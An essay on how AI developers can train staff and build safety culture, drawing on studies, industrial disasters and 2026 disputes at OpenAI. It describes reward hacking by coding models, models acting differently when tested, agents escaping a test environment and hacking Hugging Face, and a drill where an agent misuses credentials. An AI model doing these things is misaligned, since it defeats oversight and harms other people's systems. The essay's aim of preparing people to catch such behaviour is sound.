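Companies often choose a format for training before they know what people need to learn. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 24 people who teach "responsible AI", the industry's broad term for work on unfairness, privacy and other harms. One said the first requirement had been something "lightweight" that anyone could do in 45 minutes to an hour. Another had "optimized for speed" and talked about squeezing rich material into a five-minute video. A company that fixes the length first will probably choose the content to fit the time available.

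### Finding the gaps

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They rated themselves on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The results for the safety concepts were:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
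|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

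The paper's abstract overstates the gap by claiming that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, when that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

A company shouldn't simply turn this table into a syllabus. An engineer can run a training job safely without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition. People may also understand an idea without knowing its name. About 43 per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, though many of them presumably do this at work. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis.

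The sample also represents frontier developers poorly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, and only 16 per cent, fewer than 20 people, worked in industry. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, in which case the real gap is larger.

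People who knew the safety concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41 per cent of the rest. Worried people may simply read more about safety, so this difference does not show that teaching the concepts would make engineers more cautious. Field also tested whether a short text could change people's beliefs. He randomly gave participants one of three texts about technological risk or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Their beliefs barely changed, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The reading took only a few minutes, so the experiment is a fair test of circulating an article to all staff but weak evidence about training.

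In the sample, 77 per cent already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A company may have less need to persuade its engineers that safety matters than to show them what to do about it in their daily work.

Even engineers who know about a hazard may not think of it while they work. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers about security and AI coding assistants, then watched 14 of them use an assistant on a realistic task, such as writing the code that lets users update their profiles. The instructions didn't mention security. Neither did any of the 14 in their first request to the assistant, although they had just spent an interview discussing it. (One passage in the paper implies that two did.)

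Only two engineers caught security flaws. One noticed that the assistant's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished his task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it mentioned a type of attack he hadn't considered. Years of experience did not predict who caught flaws.

The study is small, its participants were early or mid-career, and the task had no consequences. One engineer admitted he would not have accepted the same code at work. Yet the interview should have made participants more alert than usual, so the result is hard to dismiss. A quiz on common security flaws would not have revealed this problem, because several of the engineers could name the flaws. They needed a habit, such as the second engineer's closing question. Bappy and colleagues recommend that companies build such habits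 into shared checklists and request templates, though they did not test whether this works.

A company should watch how people work as well as ask what they know. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how international teams assess safety culture at nuclear plants by observing operations, reading documents, interviewing and surveying staff, and examining the organisation's past decisions.

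An AI developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could start by listing the moments in its own incidents and near misses when somebody had to notice a problem. It could then trace ten past safety reports from the first suspicion to the final decision and record where each one slowed down. It could also plant a suspicious result in a practice evaluation and count how many engineers report it, and to whom. The company should tell staff beforehand that it runs such exercises and will not use the results against individuals. Otherwise, they will learn to hide mistakes.

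Some of the gaps will have nothing to do with training. If engineers recognise a worrying result but don't report it because the form takes an hour, the company should shorten the form. If they don't recognise the result, or recognise it and forget to report it, teaching and practice may help.

### What each role needs to learn

Once a company knows its gaps, it can decide who needs to learn what. The table shows a reasonable starting point for a frontier developer.

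| Role | What people should be able to do | Exercise | Evidence that they can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Explain the parts of the safety framework that affect their job, report a concern, and describe a recent incident | Send a practice report through the real channel | The report arrives and contains enough detail to act on |
| Research engineers | Spot a model that is gaming its training goal, read an evaluation result critically, and stop a run | Find planted problems in training records and test results | The share of problems they find, and how many false alarms they raise |
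| Managers | Respond to bad news without burying it or punishing the person who brought it | Act out a conversation about a failed test just before a release | An observer's notes on what they asked, promised and passed on |
| Incident leads | Contain an incident, save the evidence and notify the right people | Timed drills | Time taken for each decision, and the mistakes that recur |

For most staff, only a few specific points in the framework matter, such as who can stop a release. One educator in Madaio and colleagues' study said that employees at their company had heard of its AI principles but could not name or explain any of them. Filing a practice report guards against a similar failure with reporting channels, because some staff will discover that they can't find or access the form. Incidents used in training should be recent and, where possible, the company's own. The trainer can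 stop the story at the point where somebody could have noticed the problem and ask the group what they would have done.

Research engineers need more technical material. For example, a company might train a coding model by rewarding it when its programs pass a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program, but it can also alter the tests or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Engineers can't tell these apart from a graph of the reward, because it rises either way. In an exercise, they could read 20 high-scoring attempts, five of which cheat, and mark the ones they distrust. The trainer then shows them what they missed, and each engineer proposes a check, such as a second set of tests that the model never sees.

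Engineers need some statistics to interpret evaluation results. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 100 attempts, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 3 per cent. When nothing goes wrong in a test, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a rate of 3 per cent, a million similar requests would produce 30,000 dangerous answers. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as with real users. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues cited early evidence that models can sometimes recognise a testing environment, so a good result may partly reflect the model behaving differently when tested. Engineers should practise writing one sentence on what a result rules out and another on what it leaves open.

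Engineers also need to know when to stop a training run. They can follow a rule the company wrote before the run much more easily than they can invent one while expensive computers are working and a deadline is close. The rule should name specific signals, such as an AI agent using access that nobody gave it. One sensible arrangement lets any engineer on the project pause a run without permission, since an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, but requires a second person's approval to restart it, so that a mistaken restart would take two people making the same error. Engineers should pause a real run at least once, as a rehearsal, so they know the command works.

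Safety training is inefficient if it teaches staff to raise concerns but leaves out their managers, who are easy to overlook because they rarely work on the models. The practitioners whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed wanted to learn how to raise concerns with their managers, and the educators struggled to teach it. One interviewee described the difficulty of learning from colleagues when "you have a team lead who just shuts everyone down". In the managers' exercise, an engineer reports a poor safety result two days before a release. The manager has to find out what the engineer saw, decide who else must know that day, and say when the engineer will get an answer. The exercise works best with an ambiguous result, since hardly anyone would openly dismiss a clear one.

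Incident leads need authority as well as knowledge, because a drill is of little use if the person in charge can't give orders. Wasil and colleagues argue that emergency plans should cover whom to notify in the company and in government, and how to withdraw access to a dangerous model. Leads should practise both, including at a weekend, when the usual contacts may not answer.

### What companies have tried

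Google's researchers have described one company programme in detail. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, set out a workshop that tries to change how a whole team sees its responsibilities. It has four steps:

1. The team discusses the values behind its work and the future it hopes its technology will bring about.
2. Facilitators present a story, written for that team, which takes its technology five or ten years into the future and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants play different roles and argue against one another.
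3. The team works through conflicts between values, using moral theories as ways to look at a problem from several angles.
4. The team writes "responsibility objectives", which can go into its product requirements or its regular goals.

*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams*, a case study of the fictional story used in the second step, explains that such stories are meant to raise ethical questions about the team's own technology.

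Google has disclosed a good deal about how the workshops run but very little about their effects. The 2023 paper made a conceptual case for them and left the question of whether they work to later research. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, analysed more than 70 workshops held between 2019 and 2025, but acknowledged that they still had no formal outcome measures. Facilitators followed up with teams where they could, but did not systematically collect data on whether teams had carried out their objectives.

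The teams had also volunteered. Lange and colleagues chose this approach because engineers may resist an ethics exercise imposed on them, but the researchers have no data on the teams that stayed away, which may have the most to learn. A company could make a short course on its framework compulsory and offer longer workshops to teams that want them, though it would need another way to reach a risky project whose leader never signs up.

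The researchers' practical advice is still useful. They think engineers take a workshop seriously when it bears on their own project, when junior people can disagree, when the team feels able to act, when the facilitator understands the technology, and when the exercise supports the team's goals. Before each workshop, a facilitator talks to somebody on the team and adapts the story to the project. A safety trainer could adapt a drill the same way. But the workshops teach a different skill, and imagining what a product might do to society in ten years may not help an engineer notice a strange test result today.

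Microsoft makes responsible AI training mandatory. When a course is compulsory, a high completion rate shows mainly that the company reminded people until they finished it. Completion records help the company find staff who missed the course, but they don't show whether anyone learned anything or behaves differently. In 2025, Google DeepMind released a short course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A smaller developer could use such a course for background and save its own trainers' time for its framework, reporting channels and stopping rules, which no outside course can cover.

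Much learning happens outside courses. Most of the 16 practitioners Madaio and colleagues interviewed had learned about responsible AI at work, largely by searching for material themselves. They read books and research papers, followed people on social media and asked colleagues. Many worried about the quality of what they found, and some pointed out that a newcomer might not know what to search for. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and mostly worked at Google, so the interviews don't show how common this is. But they suggest that a company could help at little expense by maintaining one page with the current framework, reporting channels, recent incidents and recommended reading, plus the name of somebody who answers questions.

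An experienced colleague can show a newcomer how to investigate a suspicious log, but can also pass on the habit of ignoring it. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 industry educators and treated learning at work as a social process. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, cites many studies that recommend internal training, mentors and groups in which practitioners can learn from one another, but these recommendations are not measured effects.

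The educators in Madaio and colleagues' study generally preferred live teaching in small groups, especially for questions without a single right answer. Employers preferred self-study because it was easy to give to thousands of people. A company can use self-study for material such as reporting rules, and live sessions for skills that managers need to practise with other people, such as handling a difficult conversation.

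Stories may help with employees who see no reason to attend safety training. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) included participants whose companies already required them to assess possible harms. Those who treated this assessment as a formality mostly continued to do so when given ordinary material, and they listed only superficial harms. One asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Some of those given vivid stories about AI harms began to connect the stories with gaps in their own work and say how they would address those gaps. The groups were too small for statistical conclusions, and the researchers recorded intentions, which are much easier to produce than changes at work.

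### Hours and timetable for a company of 400

A hypothetical company has 400 employees, including 120 research engineers and 30 incident leads. It gives everyone two hours of training a year, plus another eight for engineers and another 16 for incident leads. The class sizes below are also assumptions.

| Group | People | Hours each | Total staff hours | Class size | Hours of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
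| Everyone | 400 | 2 | 800 | 25 | 32 |
| Research engineers | 120 | 8 more | 960 | 12 | 80 |
| Incident leads | 30 | 16 more | 480 | 6 | 80 |
| Total | | | 2,240 | | 192 |

Training takes an average of 2,240 / 400 = 5.6 hours per employee. If people work about 1,800 hours a year, that is 0.3 per cent of their working time. One trainer would spend nearly five 40-hour weeks in the classroom, plus preparation, and drills may need a second person to take notes. Live teaching is therefore practical for a company of this size, but would be harder with 100,000 employees.

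Training hours vary widely by role, which the average of 5.6 hours per person does not show. If none of the incident leads are research engineers, 250 people receive only two hours. If all of them are, 280 people receive two hours and each lead receives 26. The company could also reach the same average by sending everyone on one general course, without anyone taking part in a drill. Anyone judging a programme should therefore ask for hours by role.

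In the example, managers get only the basic course. Giving 40 managers another four hours each would add 160 hours and bring the average to exactly six hours. This would probably be the best use of that additional time, because a manager's reaction can have a large effect on a whole team.

Laboratory researchers often get their safety training late. An AI company can avoid this by requiring the first hour of the basic course before anyone gets access to its models and computing systems. The second hour could follow about six months later, when a new employee has enough experience to ask better questions. Engineers could take their eight hours in quarterly two-hour sessions, and incident leads could do eight two-hour drills a year.

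Results from phishing courses and operating rooms suggest that the benefits of training can fade within months, which is the main reason to spread the hours out. They don't establish that three months is the right interval. A company could test this by giving half its engineers a refresher after three months and the other half after six, then comparing how many planted problems each half finds just before its refresher.

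Some events should trigger training outside the regular schedule. If the company changes its safety framework, the people affected need to learn about the changes before they take effect. After a serious incident, the trainer should replace an old case study with one about the incident within weeks, while colleagues still remember the details. New kinds of model may also make an exercise obsolete. For example, engineers who have learned to check a chatbot's answers may not think to check which files an AI agent has opened.

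### A tabletop drill from start to finish

In a tabletop drill, people talk through an invented incident without touching live systems. This one takes two hours and involves an incident lead, a research engineer, a security engineer, a lawyer, a press officer and an executive who can delay a release. The facilitator tells them it is 4.40 p.m. on a Thursday, four days before the company releases a model, then reveals the following information in stages.

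| Minutes into the drill | New information | What the group has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor reports that an AI agent working on an internal coding task has used another team's password. It is still running. | Whether to stop it at once or watch it to learn more |
| 10 | The engineer who owns the task says that stopping now would lose two days' work, and asks for an hour. | Who can refuse |
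| 20 | The password also opens the storage area that holds the company's model weights. The system deletes its activity logs after six hours. | What to lock, and which records to save first |
| 35 | Another team is running a second agent with the same settings. | Whether to stop every agent of this kind |
| 50 | A journalist emails to ask about "an incident". | Who replies, whom the company must notify, and whether to delay the release |

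A note-taker records when each person suggests something and when somebody gives a clear order. Participants must say whom they would call and find that person's phone number. The facilitator does not help the group, even with hints.

After an hour, the group discusses what happened for 40 minutes. The facilitator first asks what each person knew at each point, and only later what they should have done, because people who know the ending tend to forget how unclear things looked. The executive speaks last, so that the others don't just agree.

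Suppose the notes show that within four minutes everyone wanted to stop the agent, but nobody gave the order until minute 19 because the research engineer thought the decision belonged to security and the security engineer thought it belonged to the project. The lawyer asked about the logs at minute 40, and nobody knew how to prevent the system from deleting them. An instructor who marked the drill as a success because the group eventually stopped the agent would miss the most important lessons.

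The group spends the last 20 minutes turning these findings into tasks. By Monday, the head of infrastructure will give incident leads the power to stop any internal agent. The security team will write a one-line command that preserves the logs and will test it that week. Each task has one owner, and the facilitator checks it on the due date. Six weeks later, another group does a drill on a different incident that also requires stopping an agent and saving its logs. If that group also hesitates for 15 minutes, the first drill taught six people something but did not fix the company's problem.

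If every drill simulates a real emergency, people may learn to stop everything at the first alarm. Some scenarios should therefore turn out to be false alarms, so that the group practises investigating and restarting work. Roles should also vary between drills, because the usual incident lead may be on a plane when something goes wrong. Facilitators can prepare the group for this by occasionally sending the lead out of the room ten minutes into the exercise.

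### Signs of a poor programme

A failing programme can look healthy in a board report, especially one that gives only completion rates and satisfaction scores. The educators whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed found it easy to check whether somebody had calculated a fairness score correctly but hard to assess judgement, so some relied on anecdotes and testimonials from learners. A quick test is to ask ten employees who have finished the course how they would report a worrying result. If four can't say, a completion rate of 99 per cent shouldn't reassure the board.

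The programme's history can also reveal problems. If the slides haven't changed since last year despite three near misses at the company, nobody is using those incidents to update the training. If drills always go well, they are probably too easy. If the same faults come up in every debriefing, managers may be treating discussion as a substitute for fixing them.

Attendance by role can be more informative than the overall rate. Senior researchers and executives often have the best excuses for missing a session, and staff will notice who is excused. In voluntary programmes, the company should look at which teams never come. It should also notice who talks during sessions. Lange and colleagues treat it as a good sign when junior staff speak at length, people explore disagreements, and participants call a problem "our responsibility" instead of leaving it to management.

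A course can make people worry without giving them anything useful to do. *Moral Stress in Technical Practice* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that technology workers need moral awareness, but that it also causes them stress that companies fail to account for. If engineers leave a session more anxious about their model and then find that nobody answers their reports, the next session will be harder to run. A company should therefore make sure somebody has time to deal with the extra reports before it trains staff to send them.

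## Why trained staff may still not act on what they know

Trained staff may recognise a hazard and still do nothing because a deadline is close, their pay depends on something else, or they are afraid to object. A better course can't remove these obstacles, since managers control most of them. In 2026 several former employees and the state of California accused OpenAI of putting speed before safety, which the company disputes. Other industries have clearer evidence of how these obstacles work and what supervisors can do about them.

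### Deadlines

A deadline can shift the burden of proof. Early in a project, the people who want to launch have to show that launching is safe. Once a date is fixed and others have planned around it, anyone who wants to wait may have to show that launching is dangerous, which is much harder with incomplete evidence.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this reversal before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned NASA that the cold might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. The engineers could point to damaged seals from earlier flights but could not prove that the next ones would fail, and managers overruled them.

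These engineers knew the hazard and spoke up, so a course on the hazard or on speaking up would have done little for them. The managers had more to learn, especially about how little a run of safe flights proves. Suppose each release of a new AI model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. A company would still have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten releases without one (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Its clean record would be weak evidence of whether the risk was 2 per cent or close to zero, and even weaker evidence about the risk from an eleventh model with new abilities.

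*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) describes "permanent rush cultures", in which teams make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. One of its examples is Chernobyl, where staff postponed a test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying factories with production quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor's condition had become. The paper's example of the submarine USS *Scorpion* is less convincing. The US Navy had shortened its overhaul before it sank in 1968, but investigators never established the cause.

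### Rewards

People learn what a company values by seeing whom it rewards and promotes. At her appraisal, an engineer can show that she finished a model on time, but she usually can't prove that an accident would have happened without her work. Rewards can also distort safety work. Kroll and colleagues warn that staff may carry out risk reviews as an end in themselves, whether or not the reviews reduce risk.

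Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case. When Airbus announced a more efficient plane, Boeing modified the 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots if regulators accepted the result as a variant of the old model. US congressional investigators later found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. Anyone at Boeing who argued for more pilot training was therefore arguing against one of the plane's main selling points.

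The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA managers had also overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns.

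### What Boeing's staff understood

After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to convene a panel of experts on Boeing's safety culture. By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had a formal safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The panel read thousands of pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people.

Boeing's written procedures followed international and American standards, but the panel found that the company had not organised them in a way that let all employees understand their part in the system. The procedures and the training were complicated and kept changing, which confused staff. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture.

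Fear of retaliation was also a problem. Boeing had reorganised the management of employees who did certification work for the FAA, to make it harder for managers to interfere with them. The panel thought this had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

Boeing's problem was therefore partly poor teaching, which clearer and more stable procedures might fix. But better teaching would not protect an employee's salary. An auditor who read only the procedures would have missed both problems, and the same could happen with an AI developer's safety framework. The panel did not try to show that staff confusion had caused any particular accident.

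### Fear of speaking up

An employee who objects to a release may annoy her manager immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers and may never be visible. To judge the risk to herself, she will probably look at what happened to the last person who objected. If that person lost a promotion, it can influence her more than repeated assurances in training that objecting is safe.

Companies can also discourage staff from reporting bad news without threatening anyone. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would greatly reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed. An analyst who saw the department change those assumptions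 would have learned that it responds to unwelcome results by changing the model.

Kroll and colleagues also mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". The name may have been a joke, and it's weak evidence about how Meta handled problems. More seriously, former employee Frances Haugen testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings that Instagram harmed the mental health of teenage girls.

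A company can teach everyone to speak up and protect them when they do, but still ignore what they say. Barkett and colleagues examine three disasters, including the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In all three, they find that people raised concerns through the proper channels and that their superiors followed procedure in overruling them.

### The disputes at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public argument over OpenAI's safety culture arose largely from that attack.

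David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after more than three years, during which he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches. He explained his decision in an October essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Financial Express, he objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

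OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage. Both accounts could be true, because a company can stop after an incident and still rush the rest of the time. Robinson was well placed to see how launches worked, but he is one witness, and colleagues who stayed may disagree with him. He also called the Hugging Face attack typical of the industry, so his complaint extends beyond OpenAI.

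OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, gives both sides. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company secrets. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI fired him for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Jasmine Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her job and could not get the IT department to remove it.

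OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, the company said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three's safety recommendations.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. Whoever is right, colleagues who don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, and cautious people will avoid them all. The researchers said their dismissals were already having this effect, though nobody has published a survey that would show it. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, it could reduce the problem by giving staff a list of examples of what they may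 and may not share.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta repeating the claim about culture.

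In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

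The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief". In the opening pages of its filing, it mostly infers OpenAI's culture from what went wrong. That inference is risky because a careful company can also have a serious accident. Evidence about culture would have to come from inside the company, such as messages from staff raising an alarm and records of what their managers did next. The state complains that OpenAI has given it little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence.

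Training designers need to know whether staff missed the signs or ignored them. Practice in reading logs might have helped engineers who missed the signs, but it would have made little difference if they saw them and carried on because stopping would have delayed the work. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of lost control, and a company that looks harder for such events will find more of them.

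### What outside assessors may hear from staff

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Two months later the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what they receive depends on the assessment and may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work.

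Assessors have less access to staff than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

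*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which also limit publication. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

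These rules may suit Apollo's main task of finding out whether models could secretly work against their developers. They would be a poor basis for judging safety culture, which requires private conversations with people whom management did not choose. An engineer who wants to tell an assessor that her manager hides bad results is unlikely to do so if the company must first be told about the conversation.

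### Evidence from other companies

Employees have left other developers over safety too. In February, Tech Brew (2026) covered departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But someone may leave because the technology frightens them, even if their employer handles it as carefully as possible.

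After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Many staff are evidently willing to express concern in public, but signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than telling their own manager that a test result is bad.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed seven companies in the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, and it had done so after the press exposed restrictive agreements with departing staff. This finding is more than a year old and predates California's rules on reporting channels. It is still a reason not to assume that a company with many public disputes is less open about its policies, since OpenAI had the most public disputes in 2026 but had been the most open about its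 whistleblowing policy in 2025.

Public disputes are a poor way to rank companies. Disputes become public only when employees are willing to talk and journalists are interested, so a developer whose staff are too frightened to speak may look better than one whose staff argue in the newspapers. Comparable surveys of safety climate across frontier developers would be more informative, but nobody has published any.

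### Will AI acquire a safety culture by itself?

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that AI lacks several conditions that helped other industries. Some of his reasons are stronger than others.

| Manheim's reason | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| People in AI don't agree on the risks | True of catastrophe. But engineers who disagree about extinction can still agree that an agent shouldn't use another team's password. |
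| Most harms are rare, lie in the future or affect other people, so developers get few reminders | Largely true. Surgical teams also endanger others and still improved with training, but they see their patients. |
| Checklists and drills deal with current hazards, while many AI hazards are new | True of new hazards. Staff can still practise stopping a run or saving the logs. |
| AI took its habits from universities, where few consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed, and cultures are hard to change | Robinson's account supports this. Yet airlines changed how crews behave, although many pilots disliked the first courses. |
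| AI companies don't put safety before profit, as airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals do | Too kind to the older industries, as Boeing shows. OpenAI also says it now pauses training when necessary. |
| Companies don't hire enough people who care about safety | Out of date for the largest developers, which employ substantial safety teams. Those teams may still have little say over releases. |

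Manheim's reasons support his conclusion that AI companies will not develop a good safety culture without effort, but they don't show that the effort would fail. He suggested looking for risks in advance, testing systems by attacking them, and using audits, though he thought audits help most once a company's leaders already care about safety.

Barkett and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument. They claim that an AI company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster through normalisation of deviance. They identify four causes:

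- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Each uneventful release makes the next one easier to approve.
- Divisions between teams keep bad news from the people who could act on it.
- Companies write and enforce the rules that are meant to restrain them.

The paper acknowledges that its main weakness is its choice of three organisations with well-documented disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in an accident. The departures of researchers and the revisions to safety frameworks would also fit companies that are learning from experience. To distinguish the two, the paper proposes that companies that are learning should change their frameworks when new safety information appears, while companies that are drifting should change them after competitors' releases and make the rules more permissive.

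Deviance is also hard to identify in AI development because there are few settled rules to depart from. A company's own framework can supply them. An auditor could take each of the last ten releases, list what the framework required at the time, and count the exceptions. A rising count with no accidents would be a warning. The auditor should also check whether the framework has changed, since a company can eliminate exceptions by rewriting the rules.

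Barkett and colleagues want training to cover normalisation of deviance by name, and consider this a prerequisite for their other recommendations to work, but they don't test such a lesson. Knowing about the problem evidently isn't enough to prevent it. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, years after Vaughan published her study of *Challenger*, and investigators again found that managers had come to accept damage they once considered serious. Barkett and colleagues also propose that staff put safety objections in writing and that managers answer in writing, which seems more promising because it creates a record that somebody can check.

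### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's criticism that engineers treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. They argue that a safety culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one, but that the junior employee's objection will hold only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

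Staff at an American children's hospital recorded a surgical checklist as complete but mostly skipped it, which supports this warning. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the group knew the person was only playing a role. A company could expect much the same if it appoints an official critic without giving him information, independence or any influence over decisions.

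But it would be too strong to claim that nobody can change a culture deliberately. Surgical deaths fell after Veterans Affairs hospitals set out to change how their teams worked, and Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training can substantially improve safety. A company probably can't impose a whole culture, but it can change particular habits, especially those of the people in charge.

### Coaching supervisors

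The most useful experiments on this point tried to change the behavior of supervisors rather than intervening with workers directly. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Dov Zohar and Gil Luria, 2003) reports on interventions at three companies. Each week, supervisors received feedback on how often their conversations with workers dealt with safety, which they used to work towards improvement goals. Higher-level managers also received feedback, so supervisors knew that their own bosses were paying attention.

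Supervisors talked about safety more often, workers behaved more safely, and safety climate scores rose. The improvements lasted after the intervention ended, unlike those of many training courses. Zohar and Luria credited higher managers, who kept the new habit going. In an earlier experiment, published in 2002, Zohar compared supervisors who received such feedback with others who did not. Only those who received it talked about safety more, and their workers had fewer minor injuries and wore earplugs more often.

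A likely explanation is that workers infer their company's priorities from what their boss asks about. If he asks about output every day and safety once a year, they know to sacrifice safety for output. Working with supervisors is therefore an efficient way to intervene, because one supervisor's habits affect a whole team.

The results may not carry over fully to AI. Industrial workers take visible precautions, such as wearing earplugs, while an engineer's most important decision may be whether to trust an ambiguous test. Supervisors who know somebody is counting how often they mention safety may also learn to mention it without meaning it. But the method is easy to copy, and a developer could try it with half its teams and compare them with the rest.

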